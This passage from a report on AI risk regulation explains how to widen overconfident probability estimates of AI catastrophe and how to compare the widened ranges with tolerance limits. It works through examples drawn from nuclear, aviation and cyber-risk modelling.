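| 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.032% |

The same slope can raise estimate B thirtyfold or cut it by two thirds, depending on the probability toward which it pulls estimates. That probability is easy to choose in ice hockey because home teams won 53% of games in the season that Guthrie and Franck studied, which is close to even odds, but there is no such frequency for AI catastrophe.

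Even odds are an especially poor target for a rare event. Suppose an assessor divides the future into 1,000 equally likely outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and gives each a probability of 0.1%. Moving each probability halfway to even odds on the log-odds scale raises it to 3.1%, so the total is more than 3,000% instead of 100%. The number of outcomes depends only on how finely the assessor divides the future, so 50% cannot be the right target for each of them in general.

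Evidence about people's judgement also doesn't settle whether small probabilities should be raised or lowered. The general-knowledge experiments by Fischhoff and his colleagues suggest moving extreme estimates towards 50%. In *Dissecting Bayes*, however, participants saw a sample of points and judged how likely a value was to fall within a marked interval. Their probabilities were too high for small and medium intervals, so correcting them would mean lowering their small probabilities.

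An analyst would need outcomes for hundreds of forecasts of similarly small probabilities, made by the same assessor or comparable assessors, to justify recalibrating an estimate of AI catastrophe. Without such a record, the analyst should leave the central estimate unchanged.

### Small estimates picked out from many

Estimates near zero can be too low on average even if the forecaster is unbiased. James, Radchenko and Rava (2019), in *Irrational Exuberance*, imagine an investor who buys only bonds with an estimated default risk of 0.1%. In their simulation, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the estimate for each event is correct on average. Yet 0.4% of the bonds she buys default, four times as many as she expected.

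She selected her bonds for their low estimates. If true probabilities are spread evenly, ten times as many bonds have a risk between 0.1% and 1% as between 0.01% and 0.1%. A bond with an estimate of 0.1% is therefore more likely to be a riskier one that the agency underestimated than a safer one that it overestimated.

James and colleagues propose a two-step correction. They first replace each estimate with the average true probability of events that received that estimate. They then add the variance of those true probabilities divided by their average, capping the result at 50%. For estimates above 50%, the procedure works in the opposite direction.

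James and colleagues add the second step because they measure an error relative to the reported probability. Their reason is that reporting 0.01% when the truth is 1% might change a patient's decision about surgery, while reporting 25% when the truth is 26% would hardly affect it. Their measure treats the first mistake as about 2,500 times as serious as the second. In the earlier example with three models of AI risk, at 0.3%, 1% and 3%, adding the variance term raises the average from 1.3% to 2.1%. That figure is deliberately cautious and would be too high for a fair bet. A regulator who used it after already setting a strict limit out of caution would be allowing for the same concern twice.

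The first step depends on how the estimates are distributed, which James and colleagues learn from a large set of estimates, such as win probabilities for college football games. Their formula implies that the increase almost disappears if the estimates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, because safer and riskier events are then about equally common around any small value. Nobody knows which distribution applies to a single estimate of AI catastrophe. The correction would be more relevant to a regulator who received hundreds of risk estimates for different AI systems and approved only the systems with the lowest estimates, because those would probably include a disproportionate number whose risk had been underestimated.

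### Allowing for a flawed argument

Suppose a developer presents an argument that the probability of catastrophe is one in a million. To allow for the possibility that the argument is unsound, Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, and calculate the overall probability as

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is, the first term is just under 1 in a million and the second is 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

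If the developer's figure has an odds factor of 10, widening it by an inflation factor of 2 instead gives a 90% range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. The median stays at one in a million, and the expected probability rises to about 5 in 100,000. Both corrections raise the expected probability, but only widening changes the 90% range, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure is too small to affect a range that leaves out 5% at each end. A regulator who compared only the upper end of the range with a limit would therefore miss the flaw.

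One objection is that a flawed argument could overstate the risk as easily as understate it. Ord and colleagues accept this for risks in general, but reply that when the claimed risk is very small, almost any value it might take without the argument is higher, so allowing for a flaw raises the average. This reply is convincing for a claim of one in a million but weaker for estimates A and B. With a 10% chance that the argument fails and a 5% risk if it does, estimate A rises from 1% to 1.4% and estimate B from 0.1% to 0.59%. If the risk after a failure were 0.5% instead, estimate A would fall to 0.95%.

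Ord and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence on how often arguments fail:

- One statistical model put the share of biomedical papers that journals would retract at between 0.1% and 1%, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.
- Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1 to 2% of cases, although lives are at stake and the arithmetic is simple.
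- A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had mistakes in roughly 11% of its statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

These rates cover errors of very different importance, and few of them concern risk assessments. The safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory is a closer case. It put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is far larger than the estimated risk.

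The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the survival of the Earth and Moon despite natural collisions, and nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this and corrected the calculation when the collider had been running for five years. Their new upper limit was below one in a trillion a year, so the flawed argument had not understated the danger. The chance that an argument is flawed is therefore a poor guide to the risk if it is, and the formula includes both.

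The risk if the safety argument fails is harder to justify with a specific number. Ord and colleagues admit that very little is known about what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider. The same is true of AI, so the analyst should show the result for several values. A second argument can help if it does not share the first one's assumptions. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of both failing. Two arguments that rely on the same test results offer much less protection.

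The physicist Kevin Judd similarly argues in *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2018) that model error often leads forecasters to underestimate unlikely events. He suggests that they quote betting prices that add up to more than 100% and treat the excess as a measure of doubt about the model. For example, a forecaster might quote 1% for a catastrophe and 99.9% for its absence, which gives the catastrophe a probability range of 0.1% to 1%. This range is much like the gap between Belief and Plausibility in Lohn's brief.

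The formula suits a claim that depends on a specific argument, such as a developer's safety case. An assessor's overall judgement may already include this doubt, so the analyst should ask the assessor whether it does before adding the second term.

### Widening the inputs of a model

When a probability comes from a model, the analyst can widen the ranges of the model's uncertain quantities and recalculate. This uses the records of past errors more directly than widening the probability itself, because those records mostly concern measured quantities, not probabilities.

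Shlyakhter applied this method to a projection of sea-level rise by the climate scientist Johannes Oerlemans, who combined the effects of glaciers, ice sheets and the expansion of warming water. Widening the distribution of the projected rise with the factor from physical measurements raised the probability of a rise above 150 centimetres by 2050 from about 5 in a million to 1.8%, which Shlyakhter described as 3,400 times greater. He thought policy should rest on the second figure, which still left out uncertainty about future emissions.

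However, the printed probability doesn't match the printed projection. Shlyakhter's projection is 33 centimetres with a standard deviation of 32, so a rise of 150 centimetres would be 3.66 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding that is about 1.3 in 10,000, some 25 times the printed figure. A caption in an earlier paper by Shlyakhter and Kammen probably explains the discrepancy. It gives their own fit to Oerlemans's calculation as 33 centimetres with a standard deviation of 26, which puts 150 centimetres 4.5 standard deviations above the mean and the probability of exceeding it at about 3 in a million. Rounding in the two fitted numbers could account for the remaining difference.

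*Sea-level rise or fall?*, a letter the two men published in *Nature* in 1992, supports this explanation. Its estimate before widening is a 0.5% chance of a rise above one metre, which matches a standard deviation of 26 centimetres. A standard deviation of 32 centimetres would give a 1.8% chance.

The choice affects the ratio much more than the widened probability. Using Shlyakhter's approximation for long tails, a standard deviation of 26 gives a widened probability of about 1.6%, an increase of more than 4,000-fold, while 32 gives about 3.0%, an increase of about 230-fold. It is therefore better to quote the widened probability and be wary of the ratio, which depends on a tiny starting value that nobody knows well.

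The probability rises so steeply because 150 centimetres is far out in the tail. With a standard deviation of 26 and a simple inflation factor of 2, the probability of a rise above 33 centimetres stays at 50%, while the probability of any rise at all falls from 90% to 74%. Widening the distribution thus pulls every other probability towards 50%, which is a natural target here because it is the probability of exceeding the central projection. An assessor who directly states a 0.1% probability of AI catastrophe usually lacks this justification, because they have not derived the estimate from a quantity and a threshold.

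### How a model of cyber risk carries uncertainty

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply their elicitation method to models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model calculates expected annual damage from the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of steps such as gaining access to a network, each assuming the previous step succeeded.

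For one model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine cybersecurity experts gave ranges for these inputs at several levels of AI capability. The researchers then carried the ranges through the model:

1. They fitted a beta distribution to each expert's range for a probability, and a related curve called a PERT distribution to each range for a quantity such as the number of attackers.
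2. A computer picked one expert at random and drew a value for every input from that expert's distributions.
3. It calculated the damage from those values, then repeated the process many times to build up a distribution.

Drawing all the inputs from one expert at a time preserves the connection between that expert's answers, which Bates's simulation lost. The resulting distribution of damage was very lopsided. For the human experts, the average was higher than at least three quarters of the results.

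The method uses the experts' stated ranges without adjusting them. An analyst who wanted to correct them would widen each range before fitting a curve, using log-odds for probabilities and logarithms for quantities. The PERT distribution needs particular care because the simulation can never draw a value above its fixed maximum. Shlyakhter warned that such limits rule out large errors that have often occurred.

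Murray and colleagues looked for signs of overconfidence by comparing the width of each expert's ranges with how far that expert's best guesses were from the group's average. One might expect an expert who disagrees with the others to state wider ranges. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some adjusted their ranges much more than others. These correlations can't be used to set an inflation factor because the whole group may be wrong. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

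Widening the inputs can give a different answer from widening the final probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each with a probability of 10% and an odds factor of 3, so the stated upper end for each step is 25%. If the errors in all three are in the same direction, the stated upper end for the catastrophe is 25% cubed, or 1.6%, compared with a central estimate of 0.1%.

| Upper end of the range | k = 2 | k = 4 |
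|---|---|---|
| Widen each step, then multiply | 12.5% | 73% |
| Multiply, then widen the result | 20% | 98% |

The two methods give different results because each step's probability approaches a limit of 100% as it is widened, which holds the product down. Widening the steps is better if the evidence of overconfidence concerns judgements about individual steps, while widening the result is better if it concerns whole forecasts, including how forecasters combine the steps.

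### Combining corrections

Two corrections can each look reasonable alone, but applying both counts the same evidence twice if both come from the same evidence that people are overconfident. Suppose an analyst pulls estimate B halfway towards even odds, to 3.1%, and then widens the range with an inflation factor of 2. The upper end becomes 76%, compared with 9.1% from widening alone.

Allowing for a flawed argument can also overlap with widening, depending on how the inflation factor was calculated. The factor of about 4 from the population projections does not cover the 19% of countries that Shlyakhter and Kammen left out, so the analyst could use that share as a rough estimate of how often a forecast's basic assumptions fail. A factor above 6 already includes those countries, so the analyst needs no separate allowance.

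Even the first combination can, strangely, lower the expected probability. With a factor of 4, estimate B has an expected probability of 12%, but adding a 19% chance that the argument fails, and a 5% risk if it does, reduces this to about 11%. This happens because the widened range already implies more danger than the analyst expects from a failed argument. Either the 5% is too low or the factor of 4 is too large for this estimate, and the analyst should resolve that before publishing a combined figure.

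An analyst with enough resolved forecasts to justify moving the central estimates should move them first, then calculate a new inflation factor from the errors that remain. The old factor would usually be too large, because some of the original misses will have come from misplaced central estimates.

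## Comparing the widened range with a tolerance limit

With an inflation factor of 2, the range for estimate B runs from 0.001% to 9.1%. A regulator who wants to act on this range needs a tolerance limit, L, and a rule for comparing a range with a single number.

### Limits for AI and for other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies and regulators define risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of a harm. For example, a regulator might decide that a new AI system must not raise the probability of a cyberattack costing X dollars by more than Y percentage points. The paper leaves X and Y open and calls for a discussion of how much risk society will accept.

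The example limits an increase in risk, which suits dangers that exist without AI. The analyst should ask for a range around the increase rather than around each probability. Suppose the attack has a 5% chance of happening in a year without the system and a 5.2% chance with it. Widening the two figures separately would give ranges that overlap almost completely, and the analyst could learn nothing from them about the increase of 0.2 percentage points. For new dangers, such as AI systems escaping human control, the limit can apply to the total probability, as it does for estimates A and B below.

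*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found none that expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. Three of the companies, xAI, OpenAI and Magic, defined severity at least partly in numbers. xAI's figure is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. None of the three combines its definition with a probability that it would accept.

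Other companies use words instead of numbers. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and Cohere rates the likelihood of various harms on a scale from low to very high. An analyst cannot compare a range with "low", because one reader may take it to mean 5% and another 0.001%. Companies revise these policies, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened earlier commitments, so anyone looking for a limit should check the current version.

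Published estimates are often unsuitable for comparison with a tolerance limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) says that most of them measure what a model can do, and that a capability score is only one input to an estimate of harm. One arrangement the paper suggests is for developers to model the risk, independent experts to audit the risk model, and regulators to compare the result with a limit set in advance.

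Older industries already use such limits. The table combines figures that Koessler and colleagues cite with American nuclear limits from *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan.

| Industry | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
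| US nuclear | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in a million per reactor-year |

Between the two British figures, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

None of these harms resembles human extinction, but the British limit on an individual's risk of death is still relevant, because extinction would kill every member of the public. A regulator who refuses to let a power station expose anyone to a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 would need a special reason to accept a higher yearly chance of extinction from an AI system. The obvious reason would be that AI brings much larger benefits than a power station, and Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators should consider benefits when they set a limit.

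Over 75 years, a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 0.75%, and a risk of 1 in a million a year to about 0.0075%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 falls between these two figures, and the AI experts' 3% is above both. However, the forecasts cover all AI systems together, while the British limits apply to one plant.

Limits on accidents that kill many people vary much more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable levels from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. These levels span 11.5 in log-odds, more than the half-width of estimate B even at an inflation factor of 4, so regulators could disagree more about L than analysts do about the range.

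Someone has to choose the limit L for a global catastrophe directly and defend the choice, because extrapolating from limits for smaller accidents gives an unusable number. The Dutch nuclear limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, from 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths to 1 in a billion for 1,000. Extended to eight billion deaths, the formula gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. No developer could show that a system meets that limit, and the Dutch regulator presumably never intended the formula to be used this way.

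### Four rules for the comparison

A regulator can compare a widened range with L in at least four ways:

1. Upper-end rule: the upper end of the 90% range must lie below L.
2. Expected-probability rule: the average over the whole widened distribution must lie below L.
3. Exceedance rule: the chance that the true probability exceeds L must be small, for example below 10%.
4. Lower-end rule: the regulator rejects the system only if the lower end of the 90% range lies above L.

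The upper-end, exceedance and lower-end rules differ only in how large a chance they allow that the true probability exceeds the tolerance limit L. A 90% range leaves a 5% chance above its upper end, so the upper-end rule allows at most a 5% chance. The lower-end rule allows up to 95%, and the exceedance rule allows up to whatever figure the regulator picks.

The inflation factor rises with the confidence level, so the analyst needs a larger factor if the regulator allows only a very small chance that the true probability exceeds L. To cap that chance at 1%, the analyst compares L with the upper end of a 98% range. For that range, Shlyakhter's approximation gives factors of 2.2 for physical measurements and 4.5 for population projections, compared with 1.8 and 3.8 for a 90% range.

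Unlike the other three rules, the expected-probability rule also depends on how far above the limit the true probability might be. Suppose the limit L is 1% and there is a 5% chance that the true probability exceeds it. If the true probability would then be 2%, this adds 0.1 percentage points to the average. If it would be 80%, this adds 4 points, which alone exceeds the limit.

The choice of rule also determines who bears the burden of proof. The upper-end rule requires the developer to produce enough evidence to bring the whole range below the tolerance limit, while the lower-end rule requires the regulator to produce enough to bring it above the limit. For AI, the lower-end rule would reverse the usual burden of proof in the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries. Behrens and Özcan compared these industries and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable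 risk and developers have to demonstrate that their products are safe.

Comparing the lower end with the limit would also reward vagueness, because the less an assessor claims to know, the harder it becomes to reject a system. Estimate A, with its odds factor of 3, has a lower end of 0.11% at an inflation factor of 2, so a regulator with a limit of 0.1% would reject the system. If the assessor had given an odds factor of 10 instead, the lower end would be 0.01% and the system would pass.

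The upper-end and expected-probability rules have the opposite weakness, because they reward assessors who overstate what they know. If the assessor behind estimate B replaced "a factor of ten" with "a factor of 3", the upper end at an inflation factor of 2 would fall from 9.1% to 0.89%, below a limit of 1%.

Developers have a motive to understate the width of the range. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 166 experts surveyed generally shared the concern that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit. An understated width would be harder to spot than an understated central estimate, because readers pay less attention to the width.

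As one precaution, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a scenario into steps and giving each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, the steps might run from having the idea to releasing the weapon. An assessor who sees only one step has less opportunity to aim for a particular overall estimate.

### The rule that nuclear regulators use

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the expected-probability rule. When NRC (1999) discussed possible changes to its safety goals, it explained that the existing goals implicitly account for uncertainty because they apply to the mean of the probability distribution. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes to licensed plants, the NRC likewise asks operators to assess the expected change in the frequency of core damage and of large early releases of radioactive material.

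Because the mean rises as a distribution widens, the regulator does not need a separate allowance for uncertainty if the distribution is wide enough. If analysts have been overconfident, the mean is too low and the system looks safer than it is. The expected probability of estimate B is 0.26% before widening and 2.0% after widening by a factor of 2, so a regulator with a 1% limit would approve the system on the first figure and reject it on the second.

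Means are also convenient because they can be added together. A reactor can fail through fire, flood, earthquake or equipment faults, and according to the guide, adding the mean results for these hazards is mathematically correct. The same is not true of upper ends. If four unrelated dangers each had an upper end of 0.99%, their combined upper end would be well below 3.96%, because all four estimates are unlikely to be far too low at once.

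The same property would help with AI, where separate teams may estimate the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Suppose four such risks each have an expected probability of 0.26%, the same as estimate B as stated. Each is well below a limit of 1%, but together they come to about 1.04%. The regulator must therefore decide whether L applies to each danger separately or to all of them combined. American rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, such as explosive debris. The launch regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90 in a million.

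The NRC does not decide on the mean alone. The guide also requires safety margins and several independent layers of protection, and the staff use their judgement after reviewing the whole application. Separate NRC guidance on uncertainty highlights how uncertainties can affect the comparison between the results and the limit. In aviation, the figure of 1 in a billion per flight-hour is a maximum, but Koessler and colleagues do not report whether it applies to a mean or to the upper end of a range.

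There is a good case for using the mean for AI as well, because it is the overall probability of the harm given everything the analyst has included, which is what a regulator usually wants to limit. However, the mean depends on the assumed curve, unlike the ends of a 90% range. For estimate B with an inflation factor of 2, both curves tried earlier put the mean above a limit of 1%, but the same median and range are also consistent with a mean of 0.5%, which would be within the limit.

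### Applying the rules to estimate A

Suppose a regulator sets the tolerance limit L at 0.1% for the same harm and period as estimate A. The central estimate, 1%, is ten times that limit. The expected probabilities and chances below assume that the log-odds are normally distributed, and the exceedance rule uses a cap of 10%.

| Estimate A, L = 0.1% | As stated | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% range | 0.34% to 2.9% | 0.11% to 8.3% | 0.012% to 45% |
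| Expected probability | 1.2% | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| Chance that the true value exceeds L | 99.97% | 96% | 81% |
| Upper-end rule | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Expected-probability rule | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Exceedance rule | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Lower-end rule | Reject | Reject | Do not reject |

Before widening, the whole range lies above the 0.1% limit. It still does, narrowly, at an inflation factor of 2, and its lower end reaches the limit at a factor of about 2.1. At a factor of 4, the limit lies well inside the range, and there is a 19% chance that the true probability is below it.

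By this measure, widening has weakened a clear case for rejection. The analyst widened the range to guard against overconfidence, but the developer can now argue that nobody can be sure the system breaks the limit, and that argument would succeed under the lower-end rule.

The expected probability moves the other way, rising from 12 times the limit to 22 times and then 76 times. The same widening produces both results, but overestimates and underestimates differ greatly in size. The regulator has overestimated the risk by about one percentage point if the true probability is 0.012%, but has underestimated it by 44 points if the true probability is 45%.

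A regulator who wants to limit harm should therefore still reject the system. The 19% chance that the risk is acceptable means that better evidence could change the decision, but it does not justify approving the system without that evidence.

### Applying the rules to estimate B

For estimate B, suppose L is 1%, as in the opening example. This time the central estimate is a tenth of the limit.

| Estimate B, L = 1% | As stated | k = 2 | k = 4 |
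|---|---|---|---|
| 90% range | 0.01% to 0.99% | 0.001% to 9.1% | 0.00001% to 91% |
| Expected probability | 0.26% | 2.0% | 12% |
| Chance that the true value exceeds L | 4.9% | 20% | 34% |
| Upper-end rule | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Expected-probability rule | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Exceedance rule | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Lower-end rule | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Before widening, the estimate passes every rule. It passes the upper-end rule so narrowly that any inflation factor above 1.004 reverses the decision. Under the expected-probability rule, the average reaches the 1% limit at a factor of about 1.6. This is below even the 1.8 from Shlyakhter's physical measurements, so an analyst who thinks AI forecasters are as overconfident as physicists would reject the system under either rule. Widening cannot change the decision under the lower-end rule, because it only pushes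 the lower end further below the limit.

The chance of exceeding L rises from about 5% to 20% and then to 34%. Larger inflation factors would raise it further, but never above 50%. Increasing the factor increases the standard deviation, so L lies fewer standard deviations from the centre and the shares of the distribution on either side of L become more equal. For estimate A, whose centre is above the limit, the chance falls towards 50%. The chance approaches 50% for any limit between 0 and 100%, so with a large enough factor, the result depends very little on the estimate or the limit.

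The table shows the effect by giving the chance of exceeding a 1% limit for four central estimates, each with an odds factor of 10.

| Central estimate | As stated | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 20% | 34% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 96% | 80% | 67% |

Before widening, the chance of exceeding the tolerance limit is about 100 times as high for a central estimate of 0.1% as for one of 0.01%. The ratio falls to about four at an inflation factor of 2 and to less than two at a factor of 4. At a factor of 4, two systems would therefore be hard to tell apart by this measure even if their central estimates differed tenfold.

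This loss of discrimination may be realistic, because a tenfold difference between two estimates contains little information if assessors are as overconfident as the population projections suggest. But the loss makes the exceedance rule hard to use at large inflation factors. With a cap of 10% and a factor of 4, a central estimate must be about 1 in 130,000 or lower to meet a limit of 1%.

### How small an estimate would have to be

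The calculation can also start from a limit and give the largest central estimate that satisfies it. For the upper-end rule, the largest central odds allowed are the odds at the limit divided by r^k. Suppose L is 1 in 10,000 over the period that the estimate covers, the assessor states an odds factor r of 10, and the inflation factor k is 2. The odds at the limit are 1/9,999. Dividing them by 100 gives 1/999,900, so the central estimate can be at most about one in a million.

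| Inflation factor | Required by the upper-end rule | Required by the expected-probability rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 470,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 3.6 billion |

The expected-probability rule is more lenient than the upper-end rule at a factor of 2 but much stricter at a factor of 4, where the distribution is so wide that the most extreme 5% of values dominate the average. At that factor, a central estimate of 1 in 100 million would satisfy the upper-end rule, but its expected probability would be about 0.09%, nine times the limit. However, the figure of 1 in 3.6 billion comes from the far tail of an assumed bell curve, and no record of errors can check that part of the curve.

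The requirement again depends heavily on the stated width. With an odds factor of 3, the upper-end rule would require estimates of 1 in 30,000, 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 810,000 at inflation factors of 1, 2 and 4. At an inflation factor of 4, claiming the narrower range makes the requirement more than 100 times less strict.

Few published estimates come close to these figures. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction through AI by 2100 is about 380 times too high, even without inflation. Their 2022 estimate for extinction by 2030, one in a million, would just satisfy the upper-end rule at a factor of 2 if each of them had stated an odds factor of 10. The public's estimate of 1 in 30 million would pass more easily, but it depended so heavily on how the question was asked that it is weak support for approving anything.

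An assessor who gives a central estimate of one in a million needs reasons to think that the true probability is as likely to be below that value as above it. Stelling and colleagues list several kinds of argument that developers use to show a system is safe, including that it lacks dangerous capabilities. That argument could justify an estimate of one in a million or less for a program that only translates restaurant menus.

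It is much harder to show that the most capable systems fall within a tolerance limit. Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors do not rely on small probabilities alone to rule out their worst accidents. They all combine probability estimates with deterministic guarantees, assurances that specified unacceptable events will not happen. Touzet and colleagues argue that AI developers cannot yet offer strong guarantees because training produces systems whose internal workings even the developers do not fully understand. Without such guarantees, an estimate of one in a million depends largely on expert judgement, which nobody has tested on probabilities that small.

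The possibility that the argument for safety is flawed sets a minimum for the estimate. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is, this contributes 1 in 10,000 to the expected probability. That alone reaches the limit, however small the risk is when the argument is sound. To stay below the limit, a developer has to reduce one of the two figures, for example with safeguards that still work if the argument fails.

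These difficulties support Koessler and colleagues' view that risk limits should inform decisions about AI without determining them until risk estimates become more reliable. In the meantime, they would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safety measures, and use risk limits to help set those thresholds. Overconfidence would still be a problem, because someone has to estimate the risk at each level of ability. But the regulator would no longer have to approve or reject a system based on a single widened range.

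### A safety margin inside the limit

When choosing the limit L, a regulator may already have allowed for unreliable estimates. Koessler and colleagues explain that regulators who worry more about missing a real danger than about blocking a safe activity set stricter limits to create a margin of safety. They recommend a larger margin for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

A regulator and an analyst can both correct for the same overconfidence. Suppose a regulator would accept a 1% probability of catastrophe but sets L at 0.1% because assessors tend to underestimate. An analyst who doesn't know this takes an estimate with an odds factor of 10, widens it by an inflation factor of 2, and applies the upper-end rule. The central estimate must then be at most about 1 in 100,000, whereas 1 in 10,000 would have been enough without the regulator's margin.

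Only the part of a margin that covers errors in the estimates duplicates the inflation factor. Stelling and colleagues want margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. If the estimate describes a system as tested and the margin covers abilities that appear later, the analyst should keep both the margin and the inflation factor. The Dutch limit becomes stricter for larger accidents because the regulator is especially averse to them, not to allow for errors in the estimates.

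The regulator can prevent the confusion by publishing the probability it would accept if estimates were perfect, the margin it has added, and the reason for the margin. The analyst can then compare a widened range with that probability, adjusted for any part of the margin that covers something other than estimation error.

A regulator could also keep the whole margin and ask analysts not to widen their ranges. For an estimate with an odds factor of 10, a tenfold margin has almost exactly the same effect under the upper-end rule as an inflation factor of 2, since both require the central estimate to be about a hundredth of the probability the regulator would actually accept. For an estimate with an odds factor of 3, the same margin corresponds to an inflation factor of about 3.1. A fixed margin is therefore relatively harsher on narrow ranges, which suits a regulator who suspects that developers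 understate their uncertainty. An inflation factor is fairer to an assessor whose range is narrow because the evidence is good.

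## What to do when the widened range straddles the limit

At an inflation factor of 2, the range for estimate B runs from 0.001% to 9.1%, which includes the regulator's 1% limit, so the decision depends on the regulator's comparison rule. The regulator can also ask for more evidence, make the developer prove its case, judge something easier to observe, or use the ranges only to compare options. Each course has a drawback, and some critics would stop using these probabilities in policy altogether.

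### Narrowing the range with evidence

The odds at the 1% limit, 1/99, are about 10.1 times estimate B's central odds of 1/999. With an inflation factor of 2, the square of the odds factor can therefore be at most 10.1, so the odds factor has to fall from 10 to about 3.2. The assessor would have to narrow the stated range from 0.01% to 0.99% down to about 0.03% to 0.32%. With an inflation factor of 4, the odds factor would have to fall to 1.8. The expected-probability rule allows a larger odds factor, about 6.6 at an inflation factor of 2.

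Cutting the odds factor from 10 to 3.2 halves the width of the range in log-odds. If the assessor's knowledge resembles a sample of independent observations, this takes four times the information the assessor has now, and cutting the factor to 1.8 takes about sixteen times.

An analyst with a risk model can save effort by finding which inputs cause most of the width. Suppose estimate B's factor of 10 comes from two independent quantities, one uncertain by a factor of 9 and the other by a factor of 2. Learning the second exactly would only reduce the overall factor to 9. Narrowing the first to a factor of 2.5 instead would reduce the overall factor to about 3.2. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis and suggest testing individual parts of a model by experiment. For example, researchers can measure how much novice hackers gain from unrestricted access to an AI system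 and compare the result with the model's assumption.

Such experiments take time, and if the system would have been beneficial, the delay postpones its benefits. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that realistic tests often need many qualified participants and can themselves create security risks.

The regulator also can't assume that new evidence will favour approval. On the bell curve used earlier, estimate B has a 20% chance of exceeding the limit, so conclusive evidence would count against the system about one time in five. If the assessor narrows the range, the analyst should apply the inflation factor again, because physicists remained overconfident even as their measurements improved.

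### Treating an undecided case as a failure

The regulator can apply the upper-end rule, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Some participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured a version of this, in which AI developers would produce at least the basic risk models and outside evaluators would challenge them with independent information.

This approach will block some acceptable systems. If the widened ranges are accurate, a regulator who rejects many systems like the one in estimate B will reject four acceptable systems for every unacceptable one. That may still be the right policy, because some of the unacceptable systems would be extremely dangerous.

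A rejection can be temporary or partial. Ziosi and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers add safeguards and reassess the risk until it is acceptable. They also list more cautious forms of release, such as gradual release or hosted access, in which users reach the system through the developer's servers. A limited release can provide evidence, though mostly about harms that appear on a small scale. The assessor would need a new estimate for the limited release, because estimate B describes the full release.

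To meet the burden of proof, a developer might submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and that they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Many of the systems with the widest ranges have risks of this kind.

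### Judging capabilities and safeguards instead

AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds instead of probabilities of catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the usual procedure at its member companies, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A company first checks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, such as helping people with little skill make a known chemical weapon. If the model does, the company decides whether its safeguards make the model acceptable to release or train further.

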